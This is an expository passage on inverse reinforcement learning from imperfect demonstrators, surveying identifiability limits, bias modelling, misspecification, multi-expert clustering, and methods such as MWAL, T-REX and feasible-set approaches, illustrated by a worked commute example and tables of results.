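The learner cannot fully protect itself by hedging either. Suppose the weights on bridges and tolls can each range from −1 to 1. The loss from choosing the wrong route can be as high as 8, for example when the learner takes Route 4 for someone who dislikes both. For any mixture of routes, the losses under weights of (−1,−1) and (1,1) add up to 8, so one of them is at least 4. An even mixture of Routes 2 and 3 gives the best possible guarantee, a loss of at most 4 under all weights. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that extends this to decision problems in general, where every policy risks at least half of the largest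 possible loss.

Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. They argue that it does not help here:

1. Running a planner on a reward gives the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. The first three pairs in the table need only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are about as simple as a pair can be.
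3. Reversing the sign of the reward, and making the planner reverse it back, leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost no code. The true reward and its opposite are therefore about equally simple.
4. The true pair is probably more complex than the first three, because it has to specify the strength of every bias.

They prove the first three steps for any programming language that can express these operations briefly. Someone could invent a language that encodes the true pair as a single symbol, but only if they already knew the answer. The fourth step is a conjecture, which they support by pointing out that cultures differ over what counts as rational, that individuals change their minds about it, and that nobody has yet found a simple rule for separating people's preferences from their mistakes. Even if the conjecture is false, the third step is a problem, because a learner that cannot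 distinguish a reward from its opposite might do exactly what the person least wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that several proposed repairs fail. Counting running time as part of complexity does not help, because the planner that always outputs π runs as fast as π itself. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails because each of the three degenerate pairs has a trivial planner or a trivial reward. Requiring the two to be equally complex would rule out these three pairs but allow other degenerate pairs that divide the complexity between planner and reward.

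Looking inside the agent is more promising. In their example, Alice has a full house at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and believe from the cards that she will win, or she may want Bob to win and believe from his confidence that he will. She calls either way, but a program that calculates the odds from the cards differs from one that judges Bob's confidence. An observer can use this difference only by knowing what the program's variables represent, and the variables in a human brain aren't labeled.

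People infer each other's wishes every day, often with similar results. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share assumptions that did not come from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions. Their result does not rule out inverse reinforcement learning that starts with good assumptions. One possible assumption is that people usually act in ways that help them get what they want. This rules out the reversed reward, but it does not settle Driver A's case. It even favours the bakery explanation, under which her choice is optimal, over the habit explanation, under which it is a mistake.

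### Learning the bias from examples

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a learner could discover a demonstrator's bias without knowing its type in advance. They assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks. That assumption alone doesn't rule out the reversed reward, so each of their two methods added another. In the first, the learner knew the true reward in some tasks and used those tasks to learn how the demonstrator planned. In the second, it knew no rewards but started from an optimal planner and adjusted the planner and rewards together.

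The planner was a neural network that imitates value iteration, and the tasks were random 14 by 14 grids where seven squares carried a reward or penalty. The team simulated 12 demonstrators, including optimal, short-sighted, overconfident and time-inconsistent ones, each with and without Boltzmann noise. The first version trained on 7,000 tasks with known rewards and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. The table shows how much reward an optimal planner earned when it used the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

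| Demonstrator | Network assumes optimal | Network assumes noise | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, no rewards known | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Noisy | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Noisy and naive about temptation | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

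With the same network, learning the bias did better on average than assuming either of the usual models, but Shah and colleagues judged this gain small compared with the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. Their full results support this for the six demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner did better than both learning methods even though five of the six were biased. But the exact planner failed so badly on some noisy demonstrators that its overall average was well below that of either learning method.

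Without the extra assumption, the network in this experiment earned only 2.6% of the maximum on average. It neither started from an optimal planner nor knew any rewards, so nothing connected the learned reward to the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument predicts this kind of failure.

### When a bias makes the reward easier to infer

A mistake that the learner understands can be informative. Suppose the learner knows that Driver A thinks Route 1 is closed. Write a and b for her weights on bridges and tolls. She prefers Route 5 to Routes 2 and 3, so

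a + b ≥ 4a and a + b ≥ 4b,

which means b ≥ 3a and a ≥ 3b. Apart from the degenerate case where both are zero, both weights must be negative, and neither can be more than three times the other. A well-informed driver who takes Route 1 reveals only that neither weight is positive. Driver A's false belief therefore makes her preferences easier to infer.

That is not true of every driver. If all directions of the weights are equally likely, a well-informed driver's choice reveals an average of 2 bits of information, compared with 1.95 bits for a driver who thinks Route 1 is closed.

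Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared the two averages for a range of biases. They created each bias by altering one part of the equation that defines optimal planning. For example, shortening the planning horizon gives a short-sighted agent, and inflating the chances of good outcomes gives an optimistic one. They ran these agents in 20 random problems with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. They then applied exact Bayesian inference, with the correct model of each bias, and measured the posterior probability of the true reward.

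With 30 observed actions, every bias tested, except one based on prospect theory, beat perfect rationality in at least one setting. The best setting for each bias was chosen after seeing the results, which favours the biases. The result shows that a bias can help, but it is weaker evidence about whether people's real biases would.

Noise can help the learner infer how much better one option is than another. Suppose the learner knows which of two roads is better, but not whether the difference is 1, 2 or 3 units. A rational driver always takes the better road, so the learner can't infer the size of the difference from her choices. A Boltzmann-rational driver with β = 1 takes the worse road on 27%, 12% or 5% of mornings respectively, so the learner could infer the difference by observing enough mornings. The learner has to know β, because doubling β has the same effect on the driver's choices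 as doubling the difference.

Chan and colleagues found a similar effect in a driving simulator, where the driver had one of four possible rewards. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whichever reward she had. One who planned three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake if her reward put enough weight on speed. The learner's log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the true reward) was 1.383 for the seven-step driver. Guessing among four rewards gives 1.386, so the learner had discovered almost nothing about the reward. For the three-step driver the loss fell to 0.690, a typical probability of about 50% for the true reward.

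The benefit depends on a correct model of the agent. When the learner treated biased agents as Boltzmann-rational, inference in the random problems could be worse than ignoring the demonstrations and keeping the prior. In one of their examples, a short-sighted agent walks to a nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond her planning horizon. The Boltzmann model treats her as having considered both, so the learner infers that the distant reward cannot be much larger.

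In many of Chan and colleagues' simulations, a learner that knew the type of bias but had the wrong value for its strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. The same was true of a learner that confused a short planning horizon with steep discounting. Because all the agents were simulated, Chan and colleagues could score the learners against a true reward, but the results provide no evidence about which biases a real driver has.

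### How wrong can the model be?

According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most current algorithms assume that the expert is optimal, is Boltzmann-rational or maximises causal entropy. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines which errors in these assumptions are harmless. By its stricter standard, an error is harmless if the inferred reward ranks all policies in the right order.

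The Boltzmann model meets this standard only when the error is in β, because a wrong β rescales the reward and leaves the ranking unchanged. Other errors can change the relative sizes of the differences between rewards. Suppose that three options are worth 0, −1 and −3, but the learner infers 0, −1 and −1.5. The options are still in the right order, but under the inferred values a coin toss between the first and third is worth −0.75, which is better than the second option. The true value of the toss is −1.5, which is worse than the second option.

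A looser standard requires only that the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one. The Boltzmann model tolerates more errors by this standard, but it still does not tolerate an expert who is perfectly optimal or one who maximises causal entropy. The assumption of optimality tolerates essentially no error.

These results are yes-or-no and don't measure how much damage a small error does. Skalse and Abate (2024) measured this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* and found that a very mild misspecification can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

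The commute shows how this can happen. Suppose that a driver takes Route 1 almost every morning. The Boltzmann model with β = 1 infers her weight on bridges from how rarely she takes Route 2:

a = ¼ log(p₂/p₁).

If she takes Route 2 on one morning in a thousand, her weight per bridge is about −1.73. If she takes it on one morning in a million, it is about −3.45. Her behaviour in the two cases differs on fewer than one morning in a thousand, but her apparent dislike of bridges is twice as strong in the second. A small error in the model of her rare mistakes could therefore greatly distort the trade-off between bridges and tolls, and a planner would apply that distorted trade-off to every other trip.

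This is consistent with Chan and colleagues' finding that a roughly correct model is often good enough. They averaged results over a set of small simulated problems, whereas Skalse and Abate describe what can go wrong.

### Experts who want different things

So far, the demonstrations have come from one expert with one reward. Now suppose that two drivers share a car. One gains 1 from each bridge and loses 1 for each toll, so she takes Route 2 and earns 4. Her partner has the opposite tastes, takes Route 3 and also earns 4. Their pooled average is (2,2), the same as Driver B's, and any learner that matches it perfectly earns 2 − 2 = 0 for each of them, which is 4 less than each driver earns on their own route.

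If the recordings identify the driver, the learner can fit each person separately. If they do not, it can try to sort the trips by the reward that seems to lie behind them. Babes-Vroman and colleagues did this in 2011 with expectation–maximisation, a standard clustering technique that alternates between two steps:

1. For each trip, calculate the probability that each of the current rewards produced it.
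2. Refit each reward to all the trips, counting each trip in proportion to that probability.

For the shared car, leave out Route 5 and start with two nearly neutral rewards, (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1). Under the maximum entropy model, the first reward produced a given Route 2 trip with probability

e^0.4 / (e^0.4 + e^−0.4) = 69%.

Refitting then doubles the weights to 0.2 and −0.2, which raises the probability to 83%. Two more rounds raise it to 96% and then 99.8%, so the clusters separate the two drivers' trips. If both rewards had started at exactly zero, each trip would have stayed equally divided between the two clusters in every round.

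This method requires the number of rewards to be set in advance. Choi and Kim removed that requirement by using a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows any number of clusters, but their method uses the action-based model and so has its label bias. Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, replaced that model with maximum entropy and combined the whole search into one optimisation problem. Solving it maximises the entropy of the trajectories within each cluster, subject to the matching conditions, and minimises the entropy of the division of trips among clusters, which keeps the number of clusters small.

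They applied their method to sorting onions. Workers in a processing shed sometimes picked up onions to inspect them and sometimes just rolled them, which was faster but less accurate. A single reward explains this mixture poorly. Arora and colleagues report that, in simulation, their method learned both rewards accurately and did better than two earlier clustering methods. A simulated robot arm then sorted onions in both ways with few mistakes, although one of the two behaviours still needed improvement.

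Clustering can remove inconsistency, but it does not identify errors. Driver A's trips form a single cluster with an average of (1,1), so clustering makes her no easier to understand. A group of drivers who all make the same mistake would get their own cluster and reward. The man with two equally long walks to the station could end up with two rewards, one for each street, even though he has no preference between them.

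### Estimating each expert's errors

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, make the opposite assumption, that everyone wants the same thing and differs only in how well they pursue it. Their method, IRLEED, needs to know which demonstrations came from the same person. It gives demonstrator i a bias εᵢ, which distorts the shared reward weights θ, and a precision βᵢ, which controls how reliably the person acts on the distorted reward. For a single decision such as the commute, the probability of route τ is

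pᵢ(τ) ∝ exp(βᵢ (θ + εᵢ)·f(τ)).

The learner fits all these quantities by maximum likelihood. The difference gᵢ is demonstrator i's average features minus the model's. Each step moves εᵢ in the direction βᵢgᵢ, as in ordinary maximum entropy, and moves θ in the direction of the sum of βᵢgᵢ over all demonstrators. More precise demonstrators therefore have more influence on the shared reward. The precision βᵢ rises if demonstrator i's average reward is higher than the model's, under the reward that demonstrator appears to perceive, and falls if it is lower.

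Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that a policy learned by ordinary feature matching on pooled data earns exactly the demonstrators' average reward, if each demonstrator contributes the same number of trajectories. IRLEED can do better, but they do not guarantee that it will, because the true reward is only one of many that fit the data equally well. The predictions depend only on the product βᵢ(θ + εᵢ), so the learner could set the shared reward θ to zero and explain everyone's behaviour by the biases εᵢ alone. Beliaev and Pedarsani discourage this by penalising the squared size of the biases.

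The penalty in effect makes the learner treat what people have in common as the reward and their differences as error. Suppose that two drivers' choices fit weights of (−3,−1) and (−1,−3) with equal precision. The total squared bias is 20 if the shared reward is zero, but only 4 if it is their average, (−2,−2). This approach works if people's errors cancel out. If every driver in town wrongly thinks that Route 1 is closed, the error becomes part of the shared reward. The couple with opposite tastes have weights of (1,−1) and (−1,1), which average to zero, so the method would treat both of their preferences as mistakes.

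The first experiment suits this assumption because Beliaev and Pedarsani used their own model to generate sets of five demonstrators in a small grid, with random biases that averaged zero. Across 121 combinations of accuracy and precision, IRLEED improved on ordinary maximum entropy by an average of 30.3%. The gain was largest when demonstrators were precise but biased.

The other experiments used neural networks and compared IRLEED with IQ, the method it extends. IQ pools the data from all demonstrators. In a simulated lunar landing task with inaccurate and imprecise demonstrators, IRLEED's reward was 1.28 times the best demonstrator's, and IQ's was 0.68 times. With clean data on the simpler task of balancing a pole, the two methods did about equally well.

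Only the Atari tests used human demonstrations. Beliaev and Pedarsani combined recordings of skilled human players with data from a trained program. The recordings differed from the simulator in colour and timing, and neither method learned much from them alone.

| Game and data | IQ | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, program only | 754 | 768 |
| Space Invaders, program and people | 755 | 910 |
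| Qbert, program only | 8,092 | 8,049 |
| Qbert, program and people | 8,182 | 9,336 |

Adding the human data left IQ's scores almost unchanged and raised IRLEED's by 18% and 16%. These scores come from only five runs per game, and they measure how well the learner plays, not whether it has separated the players' errors from the reward. Beliaev and Pedarsani examined the recovered reward only in the grid. On a simulated hopping robot, IRLEED performed better than IQ with a mixture of one good, one mediocre and one very poor demonstration, but training on the good one alone still worked better.

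## Can a learner do better than the imperfect expert it watches?

IRLEED can beat its best demonstrator because it assumes that all the demonstrators want the same thing. Plain feature matching doesn't assume this. A learner that exactly matches the expert's features earns the same as the expert under every linear reward, so it can't do better. If it matches Driver A, it earns −2, when Route 1 would earn 0.

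No method that uses only the expert's averages μ_E can guarantee an improvement on the expert, because any other averages μ give less reward than μ_E under some weights. Switching from Route 5 to Route 1 raises Driver A's reward by 2 a morning, but it lowers the reward by 2 for a driver with the same averages who gets +1 from each bridge and each toll. To guarantee an improvement, the learner needs information that rules out some of the possible weights.

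We can work out how much it needs. Suppose that the information leaves a set W of possible weights, and that W is closed, bounded and convex. By von Neumann's minmax theorem,

max over μ of min over w in W of w·(μ − μ_E) = min over w in W of [max over μ of w·μ − w·μ_E].

The left side is the largest improvement on the expert that the learner can guarantee. The right side is the expert's smallest shortfall under any reward still in W. So the learner can guarantee an improvement only if the expert is suboptimal under every reward still in W.

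Driver A is suboptimal under every non-zero reward, but the best alternative is Route 1 under weights of (−1,−1) and Route 4 under weights of (1,1). A convex set that contains both weight vectors also contains their midpoint, the zero reward, under which nobody can improve on her. So to do better than her, the learner has to know something about which direction is better, not just that she makes mistakes.

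### Knowing which features are good

A designer often knows that crashes are bad and speed is good without knowing how to trade one off against the other. Syed and Schapire built their 2007 method on this kind of knowledge. They define every feature so that more of it is better, which makes all the true weights non-negative, and scale the weights to add up to 1. The learner then plays a game against an imaginary opponent. The learner picks a mixture of policies ψ, the opponent picks the weights, and the learner receives its advantage over the expert:

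v\* = max over ψ of min over w of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E].

The game value v\* is never negative. By the minmax theorem, the value is the same if the opponent chooses the weights first. The learner can then respond with the best policy for those weights, which does at least as well as the expert.

For the commute, the two features become "minus the number of bridges" and "minus the number of tolls". If the learner averages b bridges and t tolls, its advantages over Driver A are 1 − b and 1 − t, and the opponent puts all the weight on the smaller one. Only Route 1 makes both equal to 1, so the solution is to take Route 1 every morning. The learner then crosses one fewer bridge and pays one fewer toll than Driver A, and v\* = 1.

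This policy gives Driver A's route a probability of zero, so it predicts her commute about as badly as a policy can. But if she does dislike bridges and tolls, it is the best policy to recommend to her.

Solving the game directly would require a table with one column for every deterministic policy. Syed and Schapire use a multiplicative-weights algorithm instead, which they call MWAL:

1. Give every feature the same weight.
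2. Use the weights as a reward and compute the best policy for it.
3. Compare that policy's feature expectations with the expert's.
4. Shrink the weight of each feature, and shrink it most where the learner is furthest ahead. Rescale the weights to add up to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for T rounds, then return an even mixture of the T policies.

Step 4 moves weight towards the features on which the learner compares worst with the expert, so they count for more when the learner computes its next policy. With enough demonstrations, the mixture's reward is at least the expert's plus v\* minus ε, with high probability. The number of rounds grows with ln k, where k is the number of features, whereas Abbeel and Ng's original bound grows with k ln k. For 64 features, ln k is about 4 and k ln k is about 266.

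The guarantee is weaker when the expert is already perfect on one feature. The commuter who always takes Route 2 pays no tolls. She may care only about tolls, and then no route is better than Route 2, so v\* = 0. The algorithm still finds Route 1, because its weights on both features stay positive and Route 1 is the best route for any such weights. If Route 1 were closed, the game's solution would be Route 2 for this commuter and Route 5 for Driver A. The expert's behaviour therefore affects the answer only when the available routes require a trade-off between features.

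Syed and Schapire tested the algorithm in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One simulated expert drove as fast as possible and was indifferent to collisions. The other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
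| Projection algorithm | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection algorithm | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection algorithm matched both experts' figures exactly, as the ceiling implies. MWAL halved the fast expert's collisions without slowing down. If that expert always drove at top speed, no learner could beat it on speed, so v\* was zero and the theorem guaranteed only that MWAL would match the expert. The reduction in collisions would then be an improvement beyond the guarantee, as it is for the commuter on Route 2.

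Whether the learner does better than the bad expert depends on whose reward is used to judge them. An expert who tries to hit cars may be doing well by its own reward, in which case the learner does better only by the designer's. The signs the designer assumes for the reward weights would also be wrong for Driver A if she enjoys bridges and tolls. MWAL can even run without an expert, by setting μ_E to zero, and in the simulator that version drove at medium speed with no collisions.

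A designer who doesn't know a feature's sign can include both the feature and its negative. Syed and Schapire point out that doing this for every feature forces v\* to zero and turns their algorithm back into one that mimics the expert. Even one such pair removes the guarantee. If the designer includes both "bridges" and "minus bridges", the opponent can penalise departures in either direction from Driver A's average of one bridge.

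### Ranking the demonstrations

Someone who cannot say which features are good may still be able to say which of two trips was better. Suppose that Driver A once took Route 4 and tells the learner that Route 5 was better. With weights a and b on bridges and tolls, this means

a + b > 4(a + b), so a + b < 0.

Route 1 earns 0 and Route 5 earns a + b, so Route 1 must be better than both routes she compared, even though nobody has demonstrated Route 1. It is not necessarily the best route, because weights of (1, −2) also satisfy the inequality and favour Route 2.

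*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a method called T-REX. A neural network assigns a reward to each state, and the Bradley–Terry model converts the trajectories' total rewards into probabilities for their rankings. T-REX trains the network to make the actual rankings as probable as possible, then uses reinforcement learning to look for the policy with the highest learned reward. An all-zero reward gives every pairwise ranking a probability of one half, so it fits any unequal pair worse than a reward that scores the better demonstration higher.

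T-REX needs only a few demonstrations because it cuts them into short clips and assumes that a clip from a better demonstration is better than a clip from a worse one. This assumption is often false for a particular pair of clips, but pairing clips provides thousands of training examples. For most of the Atari games, Brown and colleagues used 12 demonstrations and 6,000 pairs of clips. In each pair, the clip from the better game came from the same point as the other clip or later. They hid the score and the number of lives from the network. The demonstrations came from a program at different stages of its training, and they ranked them by true score.

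| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 0.28 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.28 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. These figures slightly overstate the method's performance because each is the average from the best of three training runs. When simulated robots had to run forwards, T-REX beat the demonstrations at every level of quality for two of the three robots. For the third, a four-legged robot, it did worse than the demonstrator in one of the two tests.

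### When a ranking extrapolates wrongly

The largest improvement in the table, on Q\*bert, is poor evidence that T-REX inferred what the demonstrator wanted. Brown and colleagues compared the learned reward with the true score on games much better than the demonstrations, and the two agreed poorly for Q\*bert. The policy had found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a tactic that appeared in no demonstration. On Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner. On Hero, the reward extrapolated badly and the policy scored zero, against 13,235 for the best demonstration.

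The commute example shows how a correct ranking can mislead a learner. If Driver A takes Route 5 for the bakery, she still ranks it above Route 4. A learner that knows only about bridges and tolls still extrapolates to Route 1, which now leaves her 1 worse off each morning.

Rankings can also omit the comparison that matters. Kim and colleagues construct a case with three options, only the first of which is good. One demonstrator always takes the first option, two almost always take the second, and the last always takes the third. The rankings record only that each of the first three demonstrators is better than the last. Those three take the second option most often overall, so the ranking method gives it all the reward and gives the best option none. Adding the two missing comparisons, between the best demonstrator and each of the two mediocre ones, would correct this, so the example shows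 a problem with incomplete rankings rather than with ranking itself.

Errors in the rankings seem to do less harm. On one of the simulated robots, T-REX tolerated wrong labels on up to about 15% of pairs. Brown and colleagues paid online workers to compare videos of the Atari demonstrations and collected six votes for each pair. The majority labels agreed with the true scores on 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. With recordings of novice human players and true rankings, it beat the best human in three of five games.

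A learner can sometimes obtain rankings without asking anyone. Brown and colleagues ranked the robot demonstrations by when the program had produced them, assuming that later attempts are better, and the results were comparable in most tests. This works for a demonstrator who is still improving. But Driver A has taken Route 5 since her first day, so all her trips are equally good and their order contains no information.

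A sequel called D-REX makes its own rankings. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the method trains a copy of the demonstrator, adds noise to the copy's actions, and ranks the resulting trajectories on the assumption that more noise makes them worse. A copy of Driver A averages fewer bridges and tolls than a fully random driver, so ranking the copy first correctly implies that she dislikes them. Driver B averages more of each than a random driver, so adding noise to his copy reduces both. If he dislikes bridges and tolls, the noise improves the copy's driving, and the learner would infer the reverse of his preferences and send him along Route 4.

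### Learning from failed attempts

Labeling demonstrations as successes or failures ranks them coarsely. According to Brown and colleagues, Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson extended maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to such labels in 2016. Their learner matches the average features of the successful demonstrations while avoiding those of the failed ones. The method requires labeled demonstrations and a reward that is linear in known features.

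If the learner matches the successes exactly, the failures may have no effect on its averages. Suppose Driver A's trips on Route 5 are successes and one trip on Route 4 is a failure. Every exact match averages (1,1), so all are equally far from the failure at (4,4). If the learner is allowed to miss the successful averages slightly, it can use the failure to favour errors towards fewer bridges and tolls. Reading the labels as a ranking helps more, since "Route 5 beats Route 4" is the comparison that led to Route 1.

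Grollman and Billard used failures in another way in 2011. In their method, as Brown and colleagues summarise it, a person tries and fails to do a task, and somebody sorts the attempts into those that overshot the goal and those that fell short. The right answer then lies between the two groups, even if no attempt came close.

### Knowing how far an expert is from optimal

An estimate of how suboptimal a demonstrator is can be more informative than a label. For example, a racing team may not know what its junior drivers do wrong but may have a good idea of how much worse they are than the professionals. In 2024, Poiani, Curti and colleagues, in *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much such knowledge narrows down the reward. They describe the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that fits the evidence, rather than picking one reward.

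They assume that one expert is optimal and that each of the others, expert i, falls short of that expert by at most a known amount ξᵢ from every starting state. IRLEED estimates expertise from the demonstrations, whereas here the designer has to supply it. To see what the bound implies, write ζ(s,a) for the reward an agent loses by taking action a once in state s and behaving optimally afterwards. An expert's total shortfall is the sum of the losses from all its mistakes, so

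Σ d(s) πᵢ(a|s) ζ(s,a) ≤ ξᵢ.

The sum runs over states and the actions that the optimal expert never takes. Here πᵢ(a|s) is the probability that expert i takes action a in state s, and d(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s. Poiani and colleagues prove that these inequalities, together with the usual condition that the optimal expert is optimal, describe the feasible set exactly.

A mistake that an expert makes often therefore cannot reduce the return by much. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and ξ is 0.5. Without the bound, a single wrong action could reduce the return by up to 10. With it, the reduction is at most 0.5 if the expert always takes that action, and at most 5 if the expert takes it one time in ten. An expert who never departs from the optimal policy adds no such limits.

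In the paper's smallest example, two actions have unknown rewards between 0 and 1, and the optimal expert takes the first. The feasible rewards fill half of the unit square. If a second expert takes the other action and loses at most 0.5 by doing so, the feasible region shrinks to three eighths of the square.

The bounds can come from knowledge of why an expert is suboptimal. For example, if expert i plans with a discount factor γ′ instead of γ, the shortfall is at most

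2|γ − γ′| / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ′)].

For γ = 0.9 and γ′ = 0.89, the bound is about 1.8. For γ = 0.9 and γ′ = 0.8, it is 10, the largest shortfall possible, so it tells us nothing about the shortfall.

An upper bound on an expert's suboptimality can never exclude a degenerate reward, because every policy is optimal under such a reward. Poiani and colleagues show that their theory also works with lower bounds, where the designer knows that an expert is at least a certain amount below optimal. A positive lower bound does exclude degenerate rewards, so a failed attempt would be useful if the designer knew how far below optimal it was.

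The extra precision requires extra data. Learning the feasible set with several experts is always at least as hard as with one. When the bounds are tight, the number of samples can also grow in inverse proportion to the probability of the rarest action that a suboptimal expert takes. Poiani and colleagues give an algorithm that needs close to the minimum number of samples in this case, but it must be able to query every expert in any state. Recordings of real drivers do not allow such queries, and the paper leaves learning from them to later work.

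This approach gives the learner a more precise reward, which matters when it has to plan in a new environment. It does not by itself raise the best performance the learner can reach, because the learner already has an optimal expert to copy.

### Doing without an optimal expert

In 2026, Kim and colleagues dropped the assumption that the expert is optimal. Each demonstrator k has a declared bound εₖ on how suboptimal they are, and the learner keeps the rewards under which every demonstrator is within their bound. Checking whether a reward qualifies takes a linear program.

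For Driver A, this can be enough to find Route 1. We require the absolute values of her two weights to add up to 1, because otherwise the learner could meet any bound by shrinking the reward. Her true weights are then −½ and −½, and she falls short of Route 1 by 1. The table shows what the learner can conclude from different bounds on her shortfall.

| Declared bound | Weights that remain possible | Gain from moving her to Route 1, at worst |
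|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither weight positive | 1 |
| 1.5 | One weight may be as high as 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | One weight may be as high as 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | All | −1 |

With a bound of 1, the learner infers the signs that Syed and Schapire had to assume. If she liked both bridges and tolls, Route 4 would earn 4 and her own route would earn 1, leaving her 3 short, which is more than the bound allows. This works because her position in the square is closer to Route 1 than to the other corners. Driver B's averages are at the centre, so he is exactly 2 short under every reward of this size, and a bound on his shortfall rules out either all of these rewards or none of them.

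Kim and colleagues assume that the bounds are right, meaning that they exclude none of the rewards the learner is trying to recover. A bound of 0.5 for Driver A would rule out every reward, which would at least reveal the error. But if she likes bridges and tolls and someone sets a bound of 1, the learner will send her along the worst route for her without any sign of a mistake.

Kim and colleagues prove two results about how closely the remaining rewards agree with the truth. Both limit how suboptimal the truly best policy can look under any of those rewards. The first limit is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has small declared bounds. The second doesn't require a near-optimal demonstrator, but it does require that, for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator's bound rules it out. The proof also needs that bound to be nearly equal to the demonstrator's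 actual shortfall under a correct reward. The commute example needs a tight bound too, since a bound of 1 settles Driver A's signs but a bound of 2 doesn't guarantee any improvement.

The experiments used 20 by 20 grids with 20 portals that moved the agent to another cell. In the harder version, each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal, so adding demonstrators increased their combined knowledge without making any of them better. The score measured how far the truly best policy fell short under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps.

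| Demonstrators | Feasible set | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

Maximum entropy hardly improved, because it fitted a reward to the pooled habits of 20 people who each missed 19 portals. The score can mislead, since a constant reward would get a perfect 0. Kim and colleagues guard against constant rewards by choosing the reward in the feasible set that most separates the demonstrators from a baseline policy they assume is much worse, such as random behaviour. In the commute example, this rule would have the same trouble with Driver B as D-REX does.

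A second experiment trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic problems that require up to five calls to calculator tools. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. The learned model scored the correct answer higher than a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. Maximum entropy averaged 32%, below the 50% that a constant reward would get.

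All these demonstrators were simulated, and the grid experiment used a bound of 0.1 for each. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unknown in practice. They suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while checking the resulting policy's performance, which requires some other way to judge that performance.
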